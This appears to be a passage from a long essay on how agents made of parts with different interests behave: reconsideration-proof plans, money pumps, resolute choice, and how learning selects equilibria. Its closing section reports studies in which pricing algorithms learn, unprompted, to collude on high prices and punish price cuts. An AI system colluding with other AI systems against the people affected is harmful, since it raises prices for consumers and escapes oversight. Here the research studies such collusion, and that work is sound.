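A later self can still decide to ignore the lapse. Kocherlakota proposed a test for such cases in 1996, which Nozawa (2015) describes in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*. A plan is weakly reconsideration-proof if no self would gain by departing from it in its own period, and if every self can expect the same value after every history. If the value differed between histories, a self facing the lower value would act as though the better history had occurred. The plan is strongly reconsideration-proof if, also, no other weakly reconsideration-proof plan has a higher value.

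A personal rule that collapses after one lapse fails this test. The self after the lapse would do better to restart the rule than to give in for good. If earlier selves foresee this, the threat of collapse can't deter them. Only the version of the theory in which a lapse is evidence of weak willpower avoids this problem, because restarting the rule doesn't erase what the person has learned.

But plans that pass the test can still depend on history. In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each self chooses a level of indulgence between 0 and 1. In each period, the payoff is that period's indulgence minus the next period's. The reconsideration-proof plans are those in which every self copies the one before. A self that raises its indulgence from 0.3 to 1 gains nothing, since the next self will also choose 1. Every self expects a value of 0 whatever has happened, so none has a reason to start over.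 So one person could indulge at 0.3 forever and another with the same preferences at 1, merely because they started differently.

In another example, the next period's indulgence does twice as much harm, and a reconsideration-proof plan has each self indulge half as much as the previous one, so the habit fades away. In a third example, the selves all benefit from the same action, and the plan is to take it every time, regardless of the past. So the plan can depend on the past when the selves' interests conflict, but not when they agree.

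Kocherlakota's test fits situations where every self faces the same options. Savings change from period to period, and Nozawa later wrote about cases with changing conditions in which no reconsideration-proof plan exists. *Revision Proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) instead requires that no group of successive selves would want to revise the plan together. A self that would rather abandon a punishment then needs later selves to go along, and a suitable plan can give them reasons not to.

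Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018), in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, deal with changing wealth by letting each decision-maker ignore the past and restart the plan, or wait for a successor to start it. A plan that required its largest sacrifice at the start would fail because each decision-maker would leave that sacrifice to a successor, so good conduct has to build up gradually.

### People who can talk after being cheated

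If renegotiation weakens threats, people should collude less when they can talk after someone has cheated. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) tested this with a game in which collusion is an equilibrium if the players share an understanding that they will punish cheating. Subjects chose Low, Medium or High, and the main statistical comparison used their first-period choices in rounds 11 to 20, after they had time to learn.

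The chance to renegotiate made collusion more common, contrary to some of the theory. Before play, credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. In one treatment, subjects could choose only from a limited set of messages, and they made no credible threats even though the set allowed threats of punishment. Cooper and Kühn reported in a preliminary 2009 draft that collusion rose briefly and then collapsed when subjects couldn't communicate plans that depended on what the other did. With unrestricted chat before the game, collusion fell at first and then recovered.

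The success of explicit threats supports the basic theory of repeated games. The effect of renegotiation is harder to explain. People may enjoy punishing a cheater, or at least be less willing to forgive than the theory assumes. Talking may also punish cheaters, who have to face the other player's anger, while the victim loses almost nothing by expressing it. Parts that feel neither anger nor shame would not face this penalty, and the experiment gives little reason to expect them to collude more when they can renegotiate.

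## Whether an agent whose choices depend on history can be money-pumped

The one-period penance survives renegotiation because the injured part wants it. So a composite agent may weigh its parts' interests differently after a defection, even if the parts bargain freely. An outsider could try to profit by making a trade with the whole agent in one phase and reversing it in the next.

Suppose the whole owns a good X, worth 2 to each part, and a trader owns Y, worth 0 to part 1 and 3 to part 2. In ordinary periods, the whole weighs its parts equally and prefers X by 4 to 3. While part 1 owes a penance, the whole gives part 2 three times as much weight and prefers Y by 9 to 8. The trader waits for part 1 to defect, then offers Y in exchange for X and a fee of 0.1 from each part. When the penance ends and the weights are equal again, the trader offers X back in exchange for Y and the same fees.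 If the whole accepts both offers, it owns X again and each part is 0.2 poorer. For now, assume that the parts get no benefit from either good until the trader has left.

### Four ways of choosing

A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only one. During the penance, Y minus the fees is worth 8.6 to the whole and X is worth 8, so it swaps X for Y. Afterward, X minus both sets of fees is worth 3.6 and Y minus the first set is worth 2.8, so it swaps back.

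A naive chooser, like Strotz's spendthrift, adopts the plan that looks best now and takes the first step without asking whether it will carry out the rest. During the penance, the best plan is to take Y and keep it, which is worth 8.6, compared with 7.2 for making both swaps. But once the weights are equal again, the whole makes a new plan and swaps back, so it loses as much as the myopic chooser.

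A sophisticated chooser, like Strotz's thrifty person, predicts its later choices and adapts to them. It knows that it would swap Y back for X, so taking Y would leave it with X again, less both sets of fees. It therefore keeps X and pays nothing. The economist Peter Hammond contrasted naive and sophisticated choice in a 1976 article on changing tastes.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a fourth way in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser carries out the plan it first adopted, even if it would choose differently without the plan. If it makes its plan during the penance, it takes Y and refuses to swap back, but if it made its plan before the defection, when the weights were equal, it keeps X throughout. A resolute chooser sticks to its plan even though it could change course, whereas Strotz's precommitter does so only because he has made it impossible to do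 anything else.

### Offers that foresight doesn't stop

Looking ahead also protects Gustafsson's job candidate, who prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. He starts with the full professorship, and the dean offers him, for a fee each time, the assistant post, then the associate, then the full professorship again. If he knows all three offers in advance, he will stop after the first trade. He would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave him where he started, with less money.

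In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes a way around this, which he found in 1997. The dean now makes three offers in total and repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. The candidate will accept the last offer, because nothing follows it. He also knows that he will accept the second, so refusing the first would only reduce the number of trades from three to two. Two trades would give him the associate post, and three would give him the full professorship, which he prefers even after paying three bribes, so he accepts every offer.

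This reasoning assumes that the candidate would still trust his own judgment after making a mistake. Critics of backward induction find that implausible, since an agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to expect to do so again. Gustafsson presents a pump, devised with Rabinowicz, that doesn't need this assumption. The candidate has the full professorship, and the dean asks for $20 to let him keep it and end the discussion. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if he refuses that, for the assistant post. The candidate would accept the last offer. He would therefore accept the second, because he prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and he pays the $20 now because he prefers the full professorship to the associate post. He could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. At each step he would accept, which ends the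 discussion, so the argument doesn't depend on what he would expect of himself after a mistake. In a longer version, he loses more than a million dollars.

A similar offer works on the composite agent. Suppose the parts own X and know that one of them will defect by accident in the next period, and that each is equally likely to do so. A trader plans to return during the penance and offer a free swap of X for a good that favors the injured part. That good is Y if part 1 defected, or one worth (3, 0) if part 2 did. The trader offers to stay away if each part pays him 0.1.

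A sophisticated whole foresees that it would accept the free swap, by 9 to 8. Both goods have a total value of 3 at the present equal weights, while X minus the fees is worth 3.8, so the whole pays him to stay away. Each part agrees, since it expects 1.9 from paying and an average of 1.5 from the swap. Yet they could have kept X without paying by turning down both offers. The table compares the two traders.

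| How the whole chooses | Trader who arrives during the penance | Trader who charges to stay away |
|---|---|---|
| **Myopically** | X, with each part 0.2 poorer | Loses X in the free swap, pays no fee |
| **Naively** | X, with each part 0.2 poorer | Loses X in the free swap, pays no fee |
| **With sophistication** | X, no fee | X, with each part 0.1 poorer |
| **Resolutely, with a plan made before the defection** | X, no fee | X, no fee |

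### What a pump proves about an agent with parts

Gustafsson's arguments concern agents whose preferences stay the same throughout the offers. He uses this to answer Brian Hedden, who compares an exploited agent to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. The players also end up with an outcome they both like less than another they could have reached, and nobody concludes that either is irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, whereas a single agent wants the same thing from one moment to the next and should be able to coordinate. Hedden's comparison seems fair for the parts of a composite agent, since they do want different things.

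Rabinowicz makes a similar comparison with a married couple who own everything jointly but can each trade without the other's consent. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. If the couple starts with x, a trader can give the wife y for x, then give the husband z for y, and then give the wife x for z, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and both may know exactly what is happening.

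Rabinowicz also doubts that exploitation proves irrationality even in a single person. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that she will undergo a brainwashing that makes her too skeptical of a certain claim. She would then give the claim a probability of 1/2, although by her present judgment it would have a probability of 3/4. A bookmaker can offer her these bets:

- A bet on the brainwashing, which costs 1 and pays 5.
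- A bet on the claim, which costs 15 and pays 20, with a full refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen.
- If it does happen, a chance to sell back the second bet for 10.

Each bet is fair by her probabilities at the time. If the brainwashing doesn't happen, she loses 1 on the first bet. If it does, she wins 4 on the first bet and loses 5 by selling back the second, so she loses 1 either way. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss if the bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to each bet and will make his last offer whatever she did before. But her probabilities are reasonable given what she expects to happen to her.

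Rabinowicz admits that an agent with cyclic preferences is in a different position, because it doesn't expect its preferences to get worse. The analogy fits a composite agent better, because its parts can foresee in ordinary periods that the whole would use different weights after a defection, and each may have good reason to accept the arrangement anyway.

Some philosophers think the exploiter only exposes an inconsistency that the agent already has. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) cites David Lewis's view that someone who accepts a losing set of bets has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not a bookmaker exploits it. This diagnosis doesn't fit the two-phase pump, because part 1 always prefers X, part 2 always prefers Y, and only their influence over the whole changes.

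Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, concludes that all such arguments support having consistent preferences only for agents that can't make one decision about a whole series of offers. A trader can exploit a competent agent only if the agent decides on each offer separately, which Rabinowicz calls being disunified. Deciding on all the offers at once is difficult when they come at different times. A composite agent can protect itself in the same two ways, since its parts can either coordinate their decisions or settle on weights that don't change.

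### Whether only what lies ahead matters

Gustafsson's use of backward induction depends on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, according to which the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. Offers the agent refused and prizes it failed to win are irrelevant unless they affect what can still happen. Hammond argued in the 1980s that an agent that ignores the past in this way and carries out its plans must maximize expected utility. People who reject expected utility therefore usually give up one of these two conditions.

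The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability for "updateless" agents, which choose a policy for all the situations they might have faced and follow it even after learning which one they are in. Such an agent may accept a loss in one situation because the same policy would have brought it a larger gain in another. If this can be rational, Gustafsson's arguments don't apply to these agents.

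A composite agent that uses penances also violates the principle, since its choice between X and Y depends on whether someone has defected. But this doesn't protect it, because the trader exploits the shift in weights. An agent is protected only if its choices depend on the past in the right way, as they do under Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down.

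The whole agent can violate separability even though each of its parts satisfies it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each part considers only what may still happen, and a past defection matters to it only because the defection changes what it expects the other parts to do.

Past events might also matter in themselves. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. If only the future counted, the mother would be back in her original position and would want to toss again after every toss, and someone could charge her each time. She avoids this by treating the risk that Benjamin has already run as a reason to give Abigail the treat.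 In Machina's view, an agent that bore a risk has consumed it, even if the bad outcome never happened, and this can affect what the agent wants next.

Gustafsson thinks the example doesn't refute separability. The mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. Once we include fairness in the outcome, the mother can consider only what lies ahead and still stop after one toss.

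This answer needs a limit on how finely one may describe outcomes, because with enough detail any behavior fits some utility function. Levy discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to staying at home, but staying at home to Rome. Maurice feels it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing, so staying at home is a different outcome in each comparison and his preferences don't really form a cycle. To limit such redescriptions, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them.

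In the example, the payoffs already include everything the parts care about, and part 2 gets 3 from Y whatever the reason for it. One could defend the penance under this test by saying that part 2 also cares about receiving compensation from the offender, but that would add a new fact about part 2.

### What the fees pay for

The two-phase pump is limited in practice because the trader needs a defection to change the weights. If the parts never make mistakes, he may wait forever. If each period has a 1% chance of an accidental defection, he collects 0.4 about once every hundred periods, from a whole that produces 4 per period.

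He could try to bribe a part to defect. At δ = 0.9, a part loses a net 0.8 from defecting and the penance that follows, so he would have to pay it more than 0.8 to collect 0.4. Parts with a δ close to 1/2 are cheaper to bribe because they lose almost nothing overall by defecting.

The second limit is that we have so far assumed the parts benefit from the goods only after the trader leaves. If they instead benefit from a good in each period that they own it, a period with Y between the two trades serves as the penance, and the prospect of it deters part 1 from defecting on purpose.

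A sophisticated whole would now accept both offers. At the penance weights and δ = 0.9, a period with Y followed by a return to X is worth 9 minus fees of 0.76, or 8.24, while keeping X is worth 8. The parts end up with the same good and less money, as does someone who rents a house for a month, but the fees let them carry out a punishment that keeps them cooperating.

The parts would pay only a limited amount for this. Part 2 gains 1 from the penance and pays two fees, one of them a period later. If each fee were above 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53 at δ = 0.9, part 2 would rather forgive the defection, and the threat would no longer deter part 1. If the parts can carry out a penance without the trader, as they can in the prisoner's dilemma, they have no reason to pay him.

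Paying the trader who charges to stay away therefore looks worse. If Y is the only way to carry out a penance, the parts are paying him to remove their means of punishing each other. This does no harm if the coming defection is an accident and no others will follow. Otherwise, the parts avoid one penance but lose their reason to cooperate.

### Whether the parts can be resolute

A composite agent would do well against both traders if it were a resolute chooser, but none of its parts can bind the others to a plan. Keeping to a plan can be harder for a composite agent than for a single person, whose earlier and later selves usually have similar aims, because the part that gains from breaking the plan may have accepted it reluctantly.

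However, keeping to a plan can itself be an equilibrium. Suppose that traders visit in ordinary periods and that either part can accept offers on behalf of the whole, as in Rabinowicz's marriage. The goods again benefit the parts in each period. Part 2 can swap X for Y and gain up to 0.9 before part 1 swaps back, and each visit costs the two of them 0.4 in fees. Now suppose they agree to turn all traders away and to treat any trade as a defection. A part that accepts an offer will owe a penance that costs it 2 in the next period, so it refuses if

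2δ ≥ 0.9

which requires δ to be at least 0.45. It will serve the penance only if δ is at least 1/2. Any parts that are patient enough to cooperate in this way can therefore also keep to a policy of refusing traders. An outsider would see an agent that sticks to its plan when offered something that one of its parts wants.

One could object that this is only sophisticated choice in a larger game. Each part predicts what the others will do and takes the action that is best for itself. It turns down the trader because accepting would bring a penance, which the original decision tree left out. Gustafsson makes a similar objection to the idea that adopting a plan makes an agent unable to deviate from it. He argues that the ability to bind oneself is an extra option that the original problem didn't contain.

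McClennen would give a different reason for keeping to the plan. As Rabinowicz reads him, he thinks the later selves should comply because the plan is a reasonable compromise between their preferences and those of the earlier selves, and all of them benefit from it, not because an earlier self's decision alone can oblige them. This reasoning extends easily to parts that exist at the same time. They would turn the trader away because refusing is their share of an arrangement that benefits them all, whether or not they face a penance.

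In the 1990s, David Gauthier proposed a test for when to continue with a plan. Roughly, an agent should carry out a plan if doing so will leave it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Suppose the parts face the trader who charges to stay away, and they plan to turn down both of his offers. Part 1 then defects by accident, and the trader returns with the free swap. Part 2 gets 2 if it keeps to the plan and 3 if it accepts. Without the plan, they would have paid the trader, and part 2 would have had 1.9. Since 2 is more than 1.9, part 2 should refuse by Gauthier's test.

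Gustafsson replies that this kind of reasoning relies on an outdated comparison. The parts could have paid the trader to stay away when they made their plan, but they can't now. Part 2 has to choose between 2 and 3, and if it prefers 3, all things considered, he thinks taking 2 would be irrational. He also argues that an agent that escapes a money pump by changing its preferences concedes that something was wrong with the original ones. The parts would make the same concession if they responded to traders by adopting fixed weights.

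The two sides make different predictions about parts that can't punish each other. If a trader arrives in a period everyone knows is the last, sophisticated parts will accept any offer that benefits them, while resolute parts will still refuse. The theory of repeated games gives no reason to expect this refusal, but it treats how the parts choose as fixed, and a designer might be able to build parts that keep to plans.

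Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He suggests that an agent should choose the best of the plans that it expects to carry out once it has adopted them. A resolute agent has more such plans than others do. He regards resoluteness as a useful ability that rationality does not require. He adds that people have it to different degrees and that it tends to be weaker over longer periods. For a composite agent, the plans that qualify are those that the parts can enforce on each other, plus any that they would keep without enforcement. This seems the most sensible approach, because it makes resoluteness a fact about particular parts, which one can investigate.

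### Losses without a trader

A composite agent can lose far more through its own punishments than a trader could take from it. If the parts respond to a defection by both defecting for two periods, they lose 4 in total, ten times what the trader collects from a pair of swaps. Under grim trigger they lose 2 in every period from then on, and in either case no outsider receives what they lose.

Money-pump arguments don't address such losses directly. Gustafsson counts an agent as exploited only if it pays for something it could have kept for free by walking away. He doesn't treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because some problems force every agent to miss one. Suppose someone offers an agent a little more money each time it says yes, forever, but will take everything back and charge a fee if it never stops. Wherever it stops, even a perfect maximizer of expected utility could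 have had more by continuing for one more step.

That excuse doesn't apply under grim trigger, where the parts have a best common option and don't take it. But it is hard to say who makes the mistake, since neither part can gain by changing course alone. The whole could do better only if it can follow a plan of mutual cooperation, and it can't if neither part expects the other to keep to the plan.

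An agent can be safe from money pumps and still do badly. Mutual defection wastes half of what the parts could produce, but a trader can't lead them into it, because neither part would pay to exchange a good worth (2, 2) for one worth (1, 1). The penance wastes nothing, but it gives a trader an opening because one part gains each time the weights shift.

An outsider could make money from mutual defection only by helping the parts end it. Suppose a mediator can restore cooperation after a defection under grim trigger, for a fee that each part must pay in every later period. The parts would accept any fee below 1, because both would still be better off than without the mediator. But if they know about the mediator in advance, the only penalty for defecting is the fee. At δ = 0.9, a part gains 1 by defecting and later pays fees with a present value of nine times the per-period fee, so a fee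 below about 0.11 would leave the parts with no reason to cooperate in the first place.

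## Which equilibrium the parts settle on, and whether it lasts

A mediator can sell cooperation to the parts only if they have settled on mutual defection, and their payoffs and patience don't determine whether they do. Renegotiation rules out some equilibria, but patient parts can still settle on equal cooperation or on a division that favors one of them. Economists have therefore asked which equilibrium players reach when they learn from experience.

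If learning leads to the same equilibrium from every starting point, early accidents eventually stop affecting the agent's behavior, and an observer who arrives late enough may see behavior that a single utility function describes. If several equilibria are stable, two agents with identical parts may keep behaving differently because of early accidents.

Learning can remove only this kind of dependence on history. If the parts settle on grim trigger, a defection next year will still end their cooperation, no matter how they came to adopt that strategy.

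### When cooperation is worth the risk

Suppose each part in the running example must choose between grim trigger and always defecting without knowing the other's choice. At δ = 0.6, a part's discounted total is as follows:

| | The other plays grim trigger | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Grim trigger on both sides is an equilibrium, because a part facing grim trigger gets 5 by playing it too and 4.5 by always defecting. But compared with always defecting, a part that chooses grim trigger gains only 0.5 if the other does the same, and loses 1 if the other always defects. It should take the risk only if it thinks the other will choose grim trigger with a probability of at least 2/3.

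For other values of δ, grim trigger gains (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) against itself and still loses 1 against constant defection. If p is the probability that the other part uses it, choosing it pays when

p × (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p

which simplifies to p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The required probability is 1 at δ = 1/2, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium. It falls to 1/2 at δ = 2/3, to 1/4 at 0.8 and to 1/9 at 0.9. Tit-for-tat earns the same totals as grim trigger against these opponents, so the condition is the same for it.

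John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. Grim trigger is risk-dominant when δ is above 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium, but parts with no expectations of each other would avoid it.

### Counting the errors that end an equilibrium

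Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, explained how rare mistakes can select one equilibrium among several. Young's players choose the best reply to what they know of past play, but occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, they would stay at the first equilibrium they reached, but mistakes occasionally move them to another. As mistakes become very rare, the players typically spend almost all their time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable. In symmetric games with two strategies and two equilibria, Kandori and colleagues found that mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

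A simplified version of Young's model shows why. Suppose the parts go through many episodes, each of which is a whole repeated game with δ = 0.6. Before each episode, a part recalls a random ten of the other's last thirty choices and picks the best reply to them. If both have always defected, a part switches to grim trigger only when at least seven of the ten choices it recalls were grim trigger, so the other must have chosen it by mistake at least seven times. If both have always used grim trigger, four mistaken choices to defect can make a part switch to defecting, because the remaining six out of ten fall short of 2/3.

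If each error has a small probability ε, the parts leave mutual defection with probability of order ε⁷ and leave cooperation with probability of order ε⁴, so they will spend nearly all their time defecting. At δ = 0.8, leaving defection takes three errors and leaving cooperation takes eight, so they will cooperate nearly all the time.

The parts may take a very long time to reach the stochastically stable equilibrium, however. With an error rate of 1%, four errors in a row have a probability of one in 100 million. Parts that start out cooperating at δ = 0.6 might therefore never stop within the agent's lifetime, even though defection is stochastically stable. Making errors rarer makes the long-run prediction more accurate, but it also lengthens the wait. Halving the error rate multiplies the expected time until cooperation ends by about 16. For any agent we could observe, the starting point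 may matter more than the number of errors needed to switch equilibria.

The count also assumes that errors are equally common in both equilibria, but parts that are doing badly may experiment more. Suppose a part errs once in 10,000 episodes while it cooperates and once in 100 while it defects. The four errors that end cooperation then have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and the seven that end defection about 10⁻¹⁴. Defection now ends sooner than cooperation, although δ is still 0.6.

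*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) builds its model around this kind of experimentation. Each player forms a belief about the others' strategies, plays a slightly noisy best reply for a while, and then tests the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. It sometimes does so even if the belief passes, but less often the higher its payoff. A new belief can be very different from the old one, so how long an equilibrium lasts depends on how soon any player draws a new belief, and the worst-off player is likely to be first.

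Under their conditions, learning selects approximate equilibria in which the lowest payoff among the players is as high as possible. In the running example, this favors equal cooperation over both mutual defection and the arrangement that gives one part 2.4 and the other 1.2. But this assumes that all players become equally reluctant to experiment as their payoffs rise. A player that experiments more readily at the same payoff can shift learning toward equilibria that are better for it.

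The lowest payoff is one fixed function, so a composite agent that learns this way does maximize something in the long run. But this function isn't the weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem requires, and it ranks whole strategies rather than the actions of a single period. The selected strategies may still include punishments. Wang and Wu also find that remembering more of the past can raise the lowest payoff in the selected equilibrium but never lower it, which makes sense if players need memory to reward and punish.

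### The function that noisy learners maximize

Another model of errors leads to a different function. Suppose the parts reconsider their strategies one at a time. Each usually picks the better reply to what the other is doing, but errs more often when the error lowers its payoff only slightly. Lawrence Blume studied this kind of learning in the early 1990s.

Some games have a potential, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined as a single function over combinations of strategies. When one player alone changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, so any change that benefits the player also raises the potential. Wang and Wu note that in such games, several versions of this noisy learning select the combination with the highest potential in the long run.

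When two parts choose between grim trigger and always defecting, we can set the potential of joint defection at 0. At δ = 0.6, a part that switches to grim trigger alone loses 1, so the mixed pair has a potential of −1. If the other part follows, it gains 0.5, which brings the potential of joint grim trigger to −0.5. At δ = 0.8, the second part would gain 3 instead, so joint grim trigger would have a potential of 2.

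| Strategies | Potential at δ = 0.6 | Totals for the two parts | Potential at δ = 0.8 | Totals for the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always defect** | 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 5, 5 |
| **One plays grim trigger, the other defects** | −1 | 1.5, 4.5 | −1 | 4, 7 |
| **Both play grim trigger** | −0.5 | 5, 5 | 2 | 10, 10 |

In the standard version of the model, the share of time the parts spend at each combination is proportional to e^(potential/noise). With noise of 0.1, they would defect together about 99% of the time at δ = 0.6 and almost never at δ = 0.8.

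So the whole behaves as if it were maximizing one function, the potential, but that function need not measure how well any part is doing. At δ = 0.6, it ranks joint defection above joint grim trigger, even though grim trigger would give each part twice as much. The same happens when the parts meet only once, because a part then always gains 1 by defecting. The potential is therefore 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 for a lone defection and 2 for mutual defection, which is the ranking that explained the one-shot choices earlier. If all the parts have identical payoffs, the potential does measure welfare, because it is their shared payoff.

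Many games have no potential. If one part wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, they can cycle through the four outcomes forever, with the part that switches gaining each time. A potential would have to rise at every switch, which is impossible because the cycle returns to its starting point. The running example also loses its potential when the parts can choose a third option, cooperating unconditionally.

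Two parts begin at joint defection, with δ = 0.6. Part 1 switches to unconditional cooperation and loses 2.5. Part 2 switches to grim trigger and also loses 2.5, since it gives up exploiting part 1. Part 1 then returns to defecting and loses 0.5, and part 2 does the same and gains 1. Both parts are back where they began, but the changes add up to −4.5 instead of the 0 that a single potential would require. The claim that learning turns the parts into a maximizer of one potential therefore depends on giving them very few strategies.

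The long wait is a problem here as well. At δ = 0.8, parts that start by defecting must pass through the mixed pair, so one of them must make an error that lowers its payoff by 1. With noise of 0.1, a part would make that error about once in 22,000 revisions.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can test these ideas by having people play a prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with a fixed probability, which takes the place of δ. When a match ends, subjects usually play another with someone else. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. It looked mainly at whether subjects cooperated in the first round of a match, and the table shows how the share who did changed with experience.

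| | 1st match | 7th match | 15th match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation is an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation is not risk-dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Cooperation is risk-dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, as at δ = 0.6 in the running example, people cooperated about as little as they do in a game played once. This is evidence against the common assumption in economics that players will find the best equilibrium. One treatment in the survey had a δ of 0.75 and payoffs equivalent to those of the running example, except that a player who cooperated with a defector got the equivalent of −7 instead of 0. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but a player needed to be at least 80% confident in the other to try it, and hardly anyone cooperated.

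Risk dominance isn't enough to ensure cooperation either. In some treatments where cooperation was risk-dominant, most subjects still defected. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate at high rates only when cooperating is worthwhile even if they believe the probability that the other player will cooperate is well below one half.

Experience also changed how individual subjects played. A subject was 12 percentage points more likely to start a match by cooperating if the previous partner had cooperated in the first round, even though the new partner was probably someone else. A previous match of 15 rounds instead of 5 added another 6 points. Most subjects in one of the experiments could correctly state the average length of a match when δ was 1/2, so misunderstanding the odds probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that when people's initial confidence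 is close to the level at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, a few early experiences could lead to very different long-term behavior.

The evidence supports the first step of that argument better than the last. Past matches clearly influence later ones. But on average, cooperation rose over time where it was risk-dominant and fell by nearly half where it wasn't, as expected if learning were gradually overcoming the effects of chance. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show whether learning would eventually have overcome them.

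Dependence on history within a match is easier to establish. One experiment had 22 subjects and used payoffs equivalent to those of the running example, with δ = 0.75. An estimated 40% of play followed tit-for-tat, 21% grim trigger, 30% constant defection, and the rest a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. None fitted unconditional cooperation. The sample is small, but across the survey, too, cooperators nearly always stop cooperating if the other player defects.

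### Pricing algorithms that learn together

Computer programs can play for much longer than people, and experimenters can restart them many times. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit to expect from each action in each situation. They usually chose the price with the highest expected profit and sometimes tried another at random, less often over time. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period's prices. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

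The experimenters ran each version 1,000 times and stopped a run when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. By then, the programs were earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned over ordinary competition. Most of this gain disappeared when the experimenters gave the programs no memory or made them weigh future profits too little for punishment to deter them.

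Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both were usually back at their old prices after five to seven periods, and in more than 95% of cases the forced price cut reduced the profits of the program that made it. The researchers never observed grim trigger. Programs that experiment will sooner or later defect by accident, and under grim trigger they would then be stuck at low prices.

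In these experiments, events within a run affect behavior for only a few periods, but the history of training has a permanent effect. The two programs started out identical, yet only about a quarter of runs ended with both charging the same constant price. In the rest, one program charged more than the other, prices cycled, or both. The punishments also differed from run to run. Calvano and colleagues attribute these differences to each pair's particular history of interactions. Two agents made of such parts and trained in exactly the same way could each behave quite regularly, but differently from each other.

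It is less clear that the programs learned to punish. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, froze their strategies, and reproduced the fall and recovery of prices after forcing one program to cut its price. But they got the same response when they forced a program to *raise* its price. In 89% of pairs, the programs returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from every possible starting point.

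Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's strongest evidence concerns profit. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the best possible plan against each partner, which could involve repeated deviations, raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. High prices lasted because the programs did not try these more profitable plans. When the researchers matched each program with a partner from a different run, the gap between prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%.

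In the original paper, by contrast, about half of the runs had reached an equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only one-step improvements. They also trained most of their pairs for a fixed time and reset them at intervals. The average gain was 10.4% in the five pairs they trained until the strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had. Five pairs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the finding that the response doesn't depend on whether a price is cut or raised seems solid.

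If they are right, such parts cooperate more because their habits match than because they are in equilibrium, which makes their joint behavior more fragile. A part that learned to plan ahead could exploit the other, and replacing either part would end the cooperation, at least until the new pair learned to work together. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners and let them keep learning, the gain from collusion fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

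*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied more modern learning programs that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, a program could usually gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating, which may be too little for it to detect.

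Some of the collusion in simulations may also be temporary. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) applies stochastic stability to Q-learners that can't remember past prices. If they keep experimenting at a very low rate, they eventually reach the competitive outcome, so the high prices in earlier simulations of such programs reflect insufficient learning. The full title describes this collusion as "slow to fall", so an observer could mistake it for a stable outcome.

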